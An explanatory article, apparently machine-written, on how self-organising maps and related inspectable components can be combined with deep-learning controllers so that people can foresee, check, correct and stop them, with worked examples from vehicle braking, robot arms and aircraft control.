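# Self-organising maps and Bayesian networks alongside deep learning for control

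## Deep controllers, inspectable components and what it means to control them

A controller is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. Thermostats, autopilots and the software that drives a warehouse robot all contain one, and machine-learning researchers usually call the rule a policy. For most of the history of engineering, people wrote these rules down. Many of the most capable controllers now come from deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. Their behaviour depends on learned numbers, called weights, that are not individually labelled.

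Deep networks steer well, but a person cannot tell from their weights why a car braked or a robot turned. One response is to join the network to an inspectable component, a part whose contents a person can read and relate to things in the world. Two long-standing candidates are the self-organising map, a grid of typical situations, and the Bayesian network, a graph of named variables with stated probabilities. In a hybrid system, a deep network and an inspectable component both affect what happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier favoured Bayesian networks over neural networks because programmers can inspect them.

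### A car that brakes or drives on

To control a car approaching a pedestrian who may step into the road, an engineer could write a rule such as "if a collision is less than two seconds away, brake hard". Most conventional braking systems work this way, but no list of rules covers everything that happens on a real road. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) instead trained a deep network to brake a simulated car. Every tenth of a second, the network receives 15 numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position, along and across the road, at each of the last five time steps. It then outputs one of four actions, either no braking or a deceleration of 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared.

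The network has five hidden layers between the input and output, with 100, 70, 50, 70 and 100 units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a function that keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones. The last layer produces four numbers, one per action, and the car takes the action with the highest number. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives about 22,900 weights, a very small number by current standards.

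A training program sets those weights through reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy that maximises the total (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). In the braking car, each of the four outputs is an estimate, q(s, a), of the sum of future rewards that will follow action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program compares this estimate with r + γ · max q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Deep reinforcement learning uses a deep network to represent the estimates, the policy, or both in this kind of procedure.

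Chae and colleagues wrote the reward themselves. It penalises braking while the pedestrian is still far away, and it penalises a collision by a fixed amount plus a term that grows with the square of the car's speed. Without the speed term, the network would gain nothing by slowing down once a crash had become unavoidable. Training with this reward failed at first because simulated crashes were too rare to learn from. They fixed this by keeping a separate store of crashes and mixing ten of them into every training batch. They therefore influenced the finished controller through a reward formula with four constants and a choice of training examples, and they had to retrain the network to see the effect of changing either.

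In 10,000 simulated trials at each of 16 warning times, the car never hit a crossing pedestrian when it had at least 1.5 seconds of warning. It hit the pedestrian in 0.74% of trials at 1.3 seconds and in 61% at 0.9 seconds. Chae and colleagues concluded from the recorded braking that these collisions were physically unavoidable, since even full braking could not have stopped the car in time. But the network was trained only on warning times from 1.5 to 4 seconds, so every collision also fell outside its training range. Nobody could determine which explanation is correct by reading the network's weights.

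Deep controllers can also be trained by *behaviour cloning*, in which the network learns to reproduce an expert driver's actions instead of maximising a reward. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it to train a policy that outputs brake, throttle and steering values directly from sensor data, the car's speed and navigation commands. The resulting weights are no easier to interpret than those from reinforcement learning.

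### Why the weights do not explain the action

Researchers understand the arithmetic inside such a network, and anyone with the file can look at the numbers. For this reason, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) argues that "black box" is not quite the right term. The difficulty is connecting the numbers to concepts that people care about. The paper contrasts deep networks with two readable systems. One is a simplified autopilot made of if-then rules (if the nose drops, lift it), where an investigator can look back and see which condition triggered which response. The other is a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, with one main parameter for each, so a large number next to "age" has an obvious meaning.

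Suppose that one of the 7,000 weights between the braking network's first two hidden layers equals −0.37. That number scales the signal from one unnamed unit to another. Its effect on the brakes depends on thousands of other weights and on the current input. No weight stands for "pedestrian stepping off the kerb", and an engineer who wanted earlier braking near schools would not know which weights to change.

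*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), which studies controllers for fast airflow, argues that high reward alone is a weak basis for trust. It examines which measurements a controller uses, what it does with them, and which physical mechanism its actions exploit. If the sensors the controller relies on most are where the flow carries no relevant information, it may be exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and it would still score just as well there.

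Concerns about unpredictable neural network controllers are older than deep learning. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) traces neural networks in flight control back to the 1990s and describes a ten-year programme in which NASA and Boeing flew them on a modified F-15. In flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that adapted during flight improved pitch control under structural damage. Results were mixed when the control surfaces had faults, and at times the pilot and the adapting system together made the aircraft roll back and forth. Unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions was one of the concerns that remained after the programme, and in 2009 NASA started a new project with verification of adaptive controllers among its main aims.

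### Two senses of control, and four tests

"Control" has two meanings here. A controller controls a vehicle or a process, and people control the system that contains the controller. A system can have a lot of one kind of control and little of the other. The braking network controls its car very well, but that alone doesn't give the people responsible for the car any control over the network.

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers the second sense. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. "Controller" here means an authorised human or other outside agent, not the rule inside the machine. The system must meet two conditions: it can show its state to that agent, and it can accept and carry out instructions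 that change its state. Neither condition requires an explanation, and the specification singles out systems that cannot provide full explainability as a case where controllability can be important.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, "controllable" has another meaning. A system is controllable if, for any two states, some input can take it from one to the other in finite time. For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu with n state variables, this holds exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which roughly means that the inputs can push the state in every direction. A car that can move along a line but cannot turn is not controllable in the plane. Controllability is a property of the car and its inputs, so a car can be controllable even if nobody understands the neural network driving it.

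Controllability in what follows means how well people can foresee, check, correct and stop what a system does. It breaks down into four tests:

- Can a person foresee what the system will do in a given situation?
- Can a person notice when it is wrong?
- Can a person correct it by changing a part that they can read?
- Can a person stop it or limit what it does?

The bare braking network does poorly on most of these. Its designers can predict what it will do in a given case only by running it on that case. It outputs four numbers for any input, so it gives no warning when an input is unfamiliar. To correct it, they have to change the reward or the examples and train it again. However, an override on the brakes would stop an unreadable controller just as well as a readable one.

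European law has similar requirements for high-risk systems. Under the AI Act's rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as it stood on 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements do not include being able to repair a readable part, so the test above is stricter than the law on correction.

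Having a means of control is also different from being able to use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) places audits on a scale from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a specific setting. An auditor can tick a checklist item such as "there is a stop button" without learning whether anyone would press it in time.

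### Grades of inspectability

"Readable" also needs a careful definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that claims about interpretability mean little until someone defines the term, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through every step of the whole model, from the input and parameters to the output, in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when a node in a decision tree picks out patients with blood pressure above a stated value. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

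A model's family does not determine which of these grades it earns. Lipton pointed out that a long rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A large tree may also be easy to trace for one case, since each case takes a single path, but too big to grasp as a whole. Self-organising maps and Bayesian networks can also be hard to follow, since they can grow to thousands of units or table entries.

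Decomposability also depends on the inputs. A driver can understand a map unit that stores "40 km/h, pedestrian 12 metres ahead", but not one that stores 256 internal values from a deep network, even if the same algorithm produced both. Even a clearly labelled parameter can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

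Later papers use the same three terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can trace a ten-node tree by hand without knowing whether the training procedure would produce the same tree from next year's data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical path from input to output can be inspected. A deep network arguably qualifies under that definition, since all its arithmetic can be inspected, and the term then no longer identifies a property that helps an engineer.

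Lipton's version is more useful for control because its grades correspond to different tests, although none of the grades is needed to stop a system. Simulatability helps people predict an action. Correction requires decomposability, because an engineer who edits a part has to know what it means. Algorithmic transparency matters when a system keeps learning, because it bears on whether earlier checks still hold after retraining.

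Lipton also distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, which describes a trained model without changing it. Such explanations can be informative, but they can also be plausible and wrong. For example, Lipton discusses a system that describes a game-playing agent's strategy in words. The system is trained to match explanations given by human players rather than the agent's actual computation.

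### Where an inspectable component can sit

In the simplest arrangement, a deep network turns camera images into a few named quantities, such as a pedestrian's distance and direction, and an inspectable model chooses the action from them. A person can then check how the model chose the action, but not how the network estimated those quantities.

Designers can also build the readable part into the network as a concept layer, whose outputs they train to represent named human concepts. Everything after this layer is meant to use only those concepts, but the outputs can also carry other information, a problem known as leakage.

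In a third arrangement, the inspectable component stores an agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities the agent assigns to facts it cannot observe, such as whether a pedestrian intends to cross. The deep network may supply evidence or propose actions, while a person can read and overwrite individual probabilities.

A readable component can also be a simplified copy of a trained policy. Saulières separates these surrogates from policies that are readable by design, and lists 34 works on surrogates and 54 on readable policies. Half of the surrogates are decision trees. A surrogate is only as good as its imitation of the original policy. If the original network still controls the vehicle, editing the surrogate does not change how it drives.

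Finally, the component can be a monitor, which watches a running controller and can warn, slow or stop it. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) describes one for a line of three closely spaced vehicles in which the leader brakes hard and a deep network brakes the middle vehicle. An explicit formula gives the least total harm that constant braking could achieve. The monitor then simulates the network's plan and uses it only if the predicted harm is no greater than that minimum.

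In 5,000 simulated emergencies, the formula alone had 4,263 collisions, the network alone 3,737, and the combination 2,995. The network crashed less often than the formula but did more harm on average, a difference that collision counts alone don't show. Wang and colleagues deliberately stopped the network's training early to show the value of the check, so the results show how much a monitor can help a weak controller. Having the formula take over does not improve anyone's understanding of the network.

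A monitor's rule, at least, can be explained. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simulated highway car a shield that forbids any action breaking a 20-metre safe distance, and uses decision trees to describe the shield. One tree shows that the car may not change lanes while another car is beside it in the adjacent lane. The trees explain which actions the shield forbids, but not why the car picks one permitted action over another.

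The claim is that adding an inspectable component to a deep controller lets people foresee, check, correct and stop the system's actions better than they could with the deep network alone. This is true only if the component governs a real share of those actions and the people who read it do measurably better at all four tasks.

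## How a self-organising map works and what can be read from it

A self-organising map is a grid of units. Each unit stores one typical case as a list of numbers (a vector), in the same quantities as the measurements the map summarises. On a map of driving data, a unit that stores a speed of 40 km/h and a pedestrian distance of 12 metres might sit beside one that stores 45 km/h and 14 metres. The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in the early 1980s. His later overview, *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013), gives the typical size as a few dozen to a few hundred units, few enough for a person to look at every one.

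### Training the map

Training requires examples of the inputs, but no labels and no reward. It has four steps:

1. The program gives every unit a starting vector. Random values work, but training is much faster if the vectors are spread evenly over the plane along which the data vary most.
2. It takes one input, x, and measures the distance from x to every unit's vector. The closest unit is the best-matching unit, or winner.
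3. It moves the vectors towards the input. Unit i, which holds the vector mᵢ, changes by the rule mᵢ := mᵢ + a · hᵢ · (x − mᵢ).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with further inputs, gradually reducing the size of the moves and the number of units that move.

In the rule given in *Kohonen network* (Kohonen and Honkela, 2007), the learning rate, a, sets the overall size of the correction. The neighbourhood function, hᵢ, equals 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 for units further away on the grid. Because hᵢ depends only on grid positions, a unit next to the winner moves a long way even if its vector is nothing like the input.

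For example, a map might have three units in a row, each storing two numbers. The input is (0.8, 0.2), the learning rate is 0.5, and h is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its neighbour and 0.1 for the far unit.

| Unit | Vector before | Distance from input | h | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.990 | 0.1 | (0.135, 0.865) |
| Middle | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.424 | 0.5 | (0.575, 0.425) |
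| Right | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.141 | 1 | (0.85, 0.15) |

The right-hand unit wins. It differs from the input by (−0.1, 0.1) and moves halfway to it, which reduces the distance between them from 0.141 to 0.071. The middle unit moves a quarter of the way to the input and the left-hand unit a twentieth.

Moving the neighbours puts the map in order. Over thousands of inputs, units that are close on the grid repeatedly move in the same directions and end up with similar vectors. If only the winner moved, the units would still spread out over the data, but their positions on the grid would mean nothing. Kohonen and Honkela point out that the method would then be ordinary vector quantisation, which represents data by a set of unordered typical cases.

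Kohonen recommends a neighbourhood that starts at about half the grid's diameter and shrinks over roughly the first 1,000 steps. This phase sets the overall layout, and training then refines the vectors over about ten times as many steps. The neighbourhood's width should stay above half the spacing between units, because training can no longer order the map if the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing.

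For practical work, Kohonen recommends a batch version with no learning rate. It assigns every input to its winning unit, then replaces all the units' vectors at once. Each unit's new vector is an average of the inputs assigned to it and to nearby units, weighted by h. The batch version usually needs a few to a few dozen rounds, and it converges about ten times faster than the stepwise one.

### Reading a trained map

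A unit's vector is the simplest thing to read, and it contains physical quantities if the inputs did. Software can also colour the whole grid by one variable at a time, so that one picture shows where on the map speeds are high and another shows where pedestrians are near.

The U-matrix (unified distance matrix) shades the grid by the distance between the vectors of neighbouring units, so groups of similar units appear as light patches with dark borders. In the three-unit example, the distance between left and middle is 0.62 after the update, and the distance between middle and right is 0.39. On a larger map, a border between "pedestrian waiting" and "pedestrian crossing" would appear as a dark line. Kohonen describes a map of 3,661 virus-derived sequences in human DNA, on which the darkest borders separated three major groups. The map also revealed a group of sequences that was new to researchers.

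A unit's hit count is the number of inputs for which it is the winner. Hit counts show which situations are common in the data and which units have too few examples to be trusted. Kohonen's rough guide is an average of about 50 inputs per unit. A person can also look up the inputs assigned to a unit. *Queryable Self-Organizing Maps* (Martins, 2026) presents MapDB, a prototype that makes a map's units, neighbours and assignments available to ordinary database queries. An engineer could use a similar tool to retrieve every recorded moment assigned to a puzzling unit.

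If the inputs come from a running system, the successive winners trace a path across the grid. During an approach to a crossing, the path might move steadily from units that represent distant pedestrians to units that represent close ones. A sudden jump could mean that the situation has changed abruptly or that the map has placed two similar situations far apart. The path alone does not show which.

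### Two measures of error

Two standard measures help to judge how far such readings can be trusted. Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*, define quantisation error as the average distance between an input and its best-matching unit:

QE = (1/N) · Σ ‖x − m_c‖,

where N is the number of inputs and m_c is the winner's vector for input x. It measures how much detail a reader loses by looking at the unit instead of the input. The distance is also useful for a single input: if it is unusually large, the situation is probably unlike the training data.

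Topographic error is the share of inputs whose best and second-best units are not adjacent on the grid. It measures how well closeness on the map reflects closeness in the data. When the error is high, the individual vectors may still be accurate, but the borders and paths are unreliable.

A map can have a low quantisation error but a high topographic error, or the reverse. Forest and colleagues reproduce an example in which a chain of units represents points scattered over a flat strip. A chain that bends to follow the points has the lower quantisation error, while a straight chain has the lower topographic error.

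*A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (Amos, 2026) shows the same trade-off at a very large scale, mapping 29.9 million medical articles by their subject headings. As the map grew from 1,024 units to 1,048,576, quantisation error on articles left out of training fell from 0.524 to 0.344, while topographic error rose from 1% to 4.5%. The neighbourhood function affected topographic error more than map size did. On a map of 16,384 units, replacing one version of the function with another cut topographic error from 21% to 3% and raised quantisation error from 0.422 to 0.460. Choosing between these two maps by quantisation error alone would favour the one on which a fifth of the articles had two best-matching units that were not adjacent.

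Low errors can also be misleading. According to *Self-organising maps in the analysis of strains of human abdominal wall* (2023), both measures look best when a map has overfitted, for instance because it has as many units as data points. Testing on new inputs, as Amos did, guards against this. But a map with a million units is hard to inspect even if its errors are low. Amos's largest map has about 28 articles per unit, below Kohonen's guideline of 50, and a fifth of its units have no articles.

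### Limits on what the map can show

A person has to label the map's units. Kohonen describes the usual procedure: each unit gets the class that most of its inputs belong to or, if it has too few inputs, the most common class among the inputs nearest to it. The label can hide a large minority. A unit that best matches 60 moments with a waiting pedestrian and 40 with a crossing one would be labelled "waiting".

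A unit's vector can also mislead because it is an average. If half of a unit's pedestrians stand still and half walk at 1.4 metres per second, the vector records a speed of 0.7, although none of them moves at that speed. Amos gives a real example, a 50-by-50 map of the medical literature in which each unit averages about 12,000 articles. The whole literature on CAR-T cell therapy, a cancer treatment, falls on one or two units. The map places the therapy correctly next to other cancer immunotherapy, but readers cannot use it to distinguish lymphoma trials from work on managing side effects.

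The result also depends on how the program measures the distance between the input and each unit. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h with a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. One unit holds 50 km/h and 12 metres, and another holds 40 km/h and 20 metres. Their distances from the input are 10 and 8, so the second unit wins. If the engineer records speed in metres per second instead, the speed difference shrinks from 10 to 2.8 and the first unit wins.

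A common remedy is to rescale every variable to the same variance. Kohonen and Honkela say this is useful in many cases, but that no simple rule exists for variables of different kinds. Variables with equal variance can also differ in importance. A driver, for example, cares more about the distance to a pedestrian than about the outside temperature. Raw images are even harder to handle, because a small shift or a change in lighting alters many pixels at once. Kohonen therefore advises extracting stable features before training, which later systems do with deep networks.

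A flat grid has to fold to fit data that vary in more than two independent ways, and the folds put similar inputs on distant units. The *topographic product*, another measure that Forest and colleagues cover, tests for this by comparing each unit's nearest neighbours on the grid with its nearest neighbours in the data space. A negative value suggests that the grid has too few dimensions, and a positive value too many. However, the measure uses only the unit vectors, so it can't distinguish a bad fold from a grid that correctly follows a curved surface in the data.

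Adding a third dimension to the grid would reduce the folding. But *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025) notes that three-dimensional maps need many more units and are harder to read, which removes much of the reason for using a map.

The last limit is that the original algorithm has no known energy function, a single quantity that training reduces. Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026) explain in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions* that the winner changes abruptly when an input crosses the boundary between two units, so the updates do not in general follow the slope of any one function. Forest and colleagues describe training as minimising *distortion*, which is the squared distance from each input to all the units, weighted by h. Strictly, this requires the winner to be the unit with the lowest weighted distance, counting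 its neighbours, instead of the unit closest to the input.

There is no general proof that training settles on a good layout. Kohonen and Honkela report that mathematicians have fully analysed only the one-dimensional case, and they suggest trying several dozen random starts and keeping the map with the lowest quantisation error. Amos avoids the randomness by using a fixed starting plane and batch training, so the same data always produce the same map. Retraining on new data can still move a situation to a different unit, so people have to check the labels again afterwards. In Lipton's terms, a map with meaningful inputs is decomposable but lacks algorithmic transparency.

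### Growing, probabilistic and recent versions

Growing neural gas drops the fixed grid. Fritzke's *A Growing Neural Gas Network Learns Topologies* describes a network that starts small and adds units and links until it meets a performance target. For each input, it links the two closest units, then moves the closest one and its linked neighbours towards the input. It removes links that go unused for long enough. At regular intervals, it adds a unit near the one with the largest accumulated error. In one of Fritzke's simulations, a network of up to 100 units grows to fit a ring.

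The links follow the shape of the data, so the network does not have to fold to fit a flat sheet. The learning settings also stay constant, so training can continue as new data arrive, which is one reason it suits the vehicle monitors that use it. However, the network cannot be displayed directly as a flat picture. Kohonen also objected that the rules for growing the network are partly arbitrary and so produce arbitrary structures.

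The generative topographic map keeps the flat grid but replaces the update rule with a probability model. It assumes that each data point is produced by taking a position on the grid, mapping it into the data space with a smooth function, and adding random noise. Training adjusts the function to make the observed data as probable as possible, an explicit objective that Kohonen's algorithm lacks. The trained model gives each input a probability for every grid position instead of a single winner, so a person can see when an input falls between two situations.

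Ubukata and colleagues propose another map with an explicit objective. It gives each input its own continuous position on the grid, and no training step can make the objective worse. They compared methods on 16 datasets by how well the neighbours on the map matched the neighbours in the data. The new method had an average rank of 1.56, against 2.31 for the generative topographic map and 3.38 for the batch map. The differences in score were small, though. The new method never beat the batch map by more than 0.016 on a score with a maximum of 1, and its lead over the generative topographic map was not statistically significant. It is also still limited by the flat grid, and some of the digits overlapped when it mapped 70,000 images of handwritten digits.

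*FloatSOM* (Xu, Klamt and colleagues, 2026) instead redraws the links between units during training. One version links two units only if no third unit is closer to both of them than they are to each other. On 14 datasets, its units represented the data more closely (lower quantisation error) than those of a fixed hexagonal grid, but with 4,096 units it took 27 times as long to train. Xu and colleagues did not report topographic error, so their results do not show that a person can rely on which units are neighbours.

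## Self-organising maps inside and beside learned controllers

A self-organising map sorts situations but does not specify what to do in them. Engineers can turn it into a controller by giving each unit a local controller, a simple rule that sets the action only when that unit is the best match. Researchers were building such controllers in the late 1980s, long before deep networks became common in control.

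### A robot arm with a rule in every unit

Ritter, Martinetz and Schulten (1992), in *Visuomotor Coordination of a Robot Arm*, simulated a three-jointed arm that had to reach targets seen by two cameras. Each camera gives the target's position in its image as two numbers, so the input, u, consists of four numbers. The controller starts with no information about where the cameras stand or how long the arm's segments are.

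The map is a block of 7 × 12 × 4 units, 336 in all. Each unit stores a typical camera input, w, and the joint angles, θ, that should bring the arm's tip to that point. It also stores a 3-by-4 table, A, of how far each joint should turn when the input changes slightly. If unit s is the best match, the joints move to

θₛ + Aₛ(u − wₛ).

The arm uses the stored angles when the target is exactly at the unit's stored point, and adds a correction proportional to the offset when the target is slightly away from it. The cameras then measure the tip's position, v, and the arm makes a second, smaller movement of Aₛ(u − v).

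After each attempt, the program uses the remaining error to improve the winning unit's angles and table, and moves those of its neighbours towards the improved values. The average error fell to about 5% of the workspace's length after 100 attempts and to 0.06% after about 6,000, or roughly 0.6 millimetres in a workspace a metre long. In a comparison run without sharing between neighbours, a noticeable error remained after 10,000 attempts.

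The map holds about 6,400 numbers, each with a known meaning. Ritter and colleagues could therefore check the units one at a time by plotting the gap between each unit's target and the point its stored angles reach. When they lengthened the last arm segment by about 15% after training, the error rose to about 1% of the workspace's length. Similar plots could have shown which units were off, but the team brought the error back down with further training rather than by editing the stored numbers.

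### From a wind tunnel to a simulated aircraft

Reaching for a target takes one or two movements, but an aircraft or a wind tunnel responds over time, so its controller also needs a model of how the machine will react. In *Local dynamic modeling with self-organizing maps*, Principe, Wang and Motter (1998) derived a linear model of the dynamics for each unit from the map's stored vectors, and fitted the models so that neighbouring ones would join without breaks.

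Motter (1998), in *Control of the NASA Langley 16-Foot Transonic Tunnel*, used this approach to control the Mach number (the airspeed relative to the speed of sound) in a wind tunnel. Each of several maps predicts the tunnel's response to one typical control setting. The program uses these predictions to compare many possible control sequences and applies the one that best meets the target. In operational runs, it did better than both the tunnel's existing controller and an expert operator. Results from a working tunnel are stronger evidence than a simulation, but the task was easy in one respect because the tunnel's control has only three settings (Cho, Principe and colleagues, 2006).

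Cho and colleagues extended the design to continuous controls, in simulations of a missile and of LoFLYTE, an uncrewed test aircraft. Each unit holds a linear model that predicts the next output, y, from recent outputs and recent control inputs, u:

y(k+1) = Σ aⱼ · y(k−j) + Σ bⱼ · u(k−j).

To control the aircraft, the program replaces the left-hand side with the desired output and solves for the current control input, u(k). Suppose that a unit's model is "next roll rate = 0.9 × current roll rate + 0.2 × aileron angle". If the aircraft is rolling at 8 degrees per second and should be rolling at 10, the aileron angle is (10 − 7.2) / 0.2 = 14 degrees. The weakness of this solution is that it divides by b₀, the effect of the current control input, so a unit with b₀ close to zero will produce huge control movements.

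The map selects the unit from past outputs alone. This avoids the scaling problem described earlier, because nobody has to decide how to weigh a degree of aileron against a degree per second of roll.

For the missile, a 10-by-10 map trained on 6,000 samples predicted the next sideslip angle with a signal-to-error ratio of 45.21 decibels, against 36.97 for a single neural network. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.5% and 1.4% of the signal. That network had only eight hidden units, so the result does not show that local models would beat a modern deep network. For LoFLYTE, Cho and colleagues trained six maps, one for each of the three rotation rates and three velocity components. After the first few seconds, the controller followed target roll and yaw rates well at constant throttle, even with noisy sensors.

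When the best-matching unit changes, the rule changes too, and the control signal can jump. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that switching between very different models could make the system unstable even if each model works well alone. They expect the map to limit this danger, since neighbouring units hold similar models. They also cite a proof that the system is stable under any order of switching if it has enough local models, but this does not establish how many a particular aircraft needs.

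An alternative is to blend the rules instead of switching between them. In *Identification and Control of Aircrafts using Multiple Models and Adaptive Critics*, Principe (2007) compared a map of 225 units with a blend of five models, each weighted by the probability of its operating regime. Their prediction scores on the missile were almost equal, at 31.7 and 31 decibels, but the map's performance fell faster as noise increased. During transitions, however, the blend's weights switched rapidly between models, while the map changed smoothly. Five models are much easier to read than 225, but no single rule accounts for a blended action.

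A person can predict one step of a map-based controller by finding the nearest unit and doing a few multiplications. Predicting a long sequence is harder, because each action affects which unit wins next. A large distance to the winning unit still indicates an unfamiliar situation. The design's greatest strength is ease of correction, since an engineer can change one unit's rule without affecting what the controller does in other regions. However, the change may create a new jump at the region's edge, and further training can overwrite the change. Stopping the machine still requires a separate override.

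An engineer has to compare many local models to find the rule that needs changing. *Visualization of Dynamics using Local Dynamic Modelling with Self Organizing Maps*, by Díaz-Blanco, Cuadrado-Vega and colleagues, describes how to display a process's dynamics using a map of this kind.

### Turning a deep policy into linear rules

A newer method, from Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé's *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025), starts from a deep policy that already works. It divides the possible states into regions and fits a linear policy in each one to imitate the deep policy. Each region is a Voronoi cell, containing every state closer to the region's prototype than to any other prototype.

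A map's units divide up the data in the same way, but this method is a relative of the self-organising map and not a map. It has no grid, and its prototypes do not pull their neighbours along during training. Adjacent regions can therefore hold very different rules, and there is no ordered picture to look at. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program starts with one region, whose prototype is the first state it observes, and one untrained linear policy.
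2. The deep policy runs for an episode. The program assigns each state, with the action taken there, to the region with the nearest prototype.
3. It trains each linear policy to reproduce the deep policy's actions in its region.
4. At regular intervals, it checks the errors along the latest episode. If the average error in a region passes a threshold at a state far enough from the prototype, that state becomes the prototype of a new region.
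5. Less often, or at the same intervals, it merges neighbouring regions whose policies have nearly the same coefficients.
6. For the last fifth of training, it leaves the regions alone and only refines the policies.

Prototypes therefore collect where the deep policy is hard to imitate, whereas a map's units collect where data are common.

Deproost and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks. In SimpleGoal, a point crosses a square to reach one corner without entering a pit in the middle. In MountainCar, a toy car must climb out of a valley with as little force as possible. They repeated the distillation dozens of times on each task and ran every resulting policy from 1,000 starting states. The region counts below are for the best policies, but the returns cover all the policies.

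| Task | Regions | Mean return, deep policy | Mean return, linear policies | Worst run, deep policy | Worst run, linear policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 13 | 16.60 | 12.66 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| MountainCar | 32 | 93.48 | 93.53 | 93.36 | 71.05 |

Deproost and colleagues conclude that the linear policies match or slightly outperform the original. Their results support this only for the average on MountainCar, where the worst run was still much worse. They also report a higher median on that task, but the two medians in their table are the same. On SimpleGoal, the mean return fell by 24%. The median fell by only 9%, but about 14% of the runs scored far below the rest, averaging −8. Entering the pit carries a 10-point penalty, and the plotted linear policy fails to avoid it from several nearby states.

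The formulas are easy to use, though. In one SimpleGoal region, the horizontal action is −0.628x + 0.406y − 0.385 and the vertical action is −0.536x − 0.010y + 0.663, where an action of 1 moves the point by 0.1. At x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, the point moves 0.08 to the left and 0.02 upwards. The goal is in the bottom left corner, so the upward movement is a mistake or at least a detour. An engineer could see this in the formula and edit the formula without retraining anything. Since the linear policies can run the task themselves, the edit would change how the point moves, whereas editing a surrogate that only describes a network would leave the network in control and its behaviour unchanged.

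The borders between regions are harder to interpret. On MountainCar, the force runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). According to the published prototypes and formulas, a stationary car gets a force of −0.98 just left of position −0.512 and +0.91 just right of it, so a tiny error in measuring the position could reverse the push. Some reversal is natural because the car must rock back and forth, but Deproost and colleagues note that the linear version has a sharper boundary than the deep policy.

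A reader cannot tell from either formula where this border lies, and has to compare the distances to several of the 32 prototypes to find it. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a region's borders hard to interpret, and suggest that a future version should draw them along single variables, as decision trees do. A reader could then locate a border, such as "speed above 40 km/h", without comparing distances.

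### More variables, more regions

Both of these tasks have two state variables, while the braking network described earlier takes 15 numbers. Splitting each number into "high" and "low" would give 32,768 combinations, too many rules for a person to read.

The number of regions need not grow that fast, because real inputs rarely fill the whole space. The robot arm's cameras supply four numbers, but the targets lie in a three-dimensional workspace, so a three-dimensional block of units is enough. Ritter and colleagues calculate that filling all four dimensions as densely as a 20 × 20 × 20 block fills three would take at least 160,000 units instead of 8,000. Greater accuracy still usually needs more units. *Performance and storage requirements of topology-conserving maps for robot manipulator control* examines the trade-off between storage and positioning error for the PUMA, a widely used robot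 arm.

Distance becomes a less useful measure of similarity as variables are added. Deproost and colleagues note that two states can count as similar because they agree on every variable but one. If that variable is the pedestrian's latest position, the controller may select a rule meant for a pedestrian who is still on the pavement. Cho and colleagues found it hard to build maps of inputs and outputs together for similar reasons, which was partly why they used only past outputs.

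### Maps trained on deep features

A deep network can compress many measurements into fewer numbers before passing them to the map. Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues (2018) trained the network and the map together in *SOM-VAE*. Their model describes sequences of data and does not control anything, but it shows what a map inside a deep controller would involve.

The encoder, a deep network, turns an input x into a shorter vector zₑ. The model then finds the map unit closest to zₑ and takes that unit's stored vector, z_q. Another network, the decoder, produces an approximation of x from the vector it receives. Training reduces the reconstruction error, pulls zₑ and z_q together, and moves the closest unit's immediate neighbours towards zₑ. Moving the neighbours serves the same purpose as the neighbourhood function in an ordinary map.

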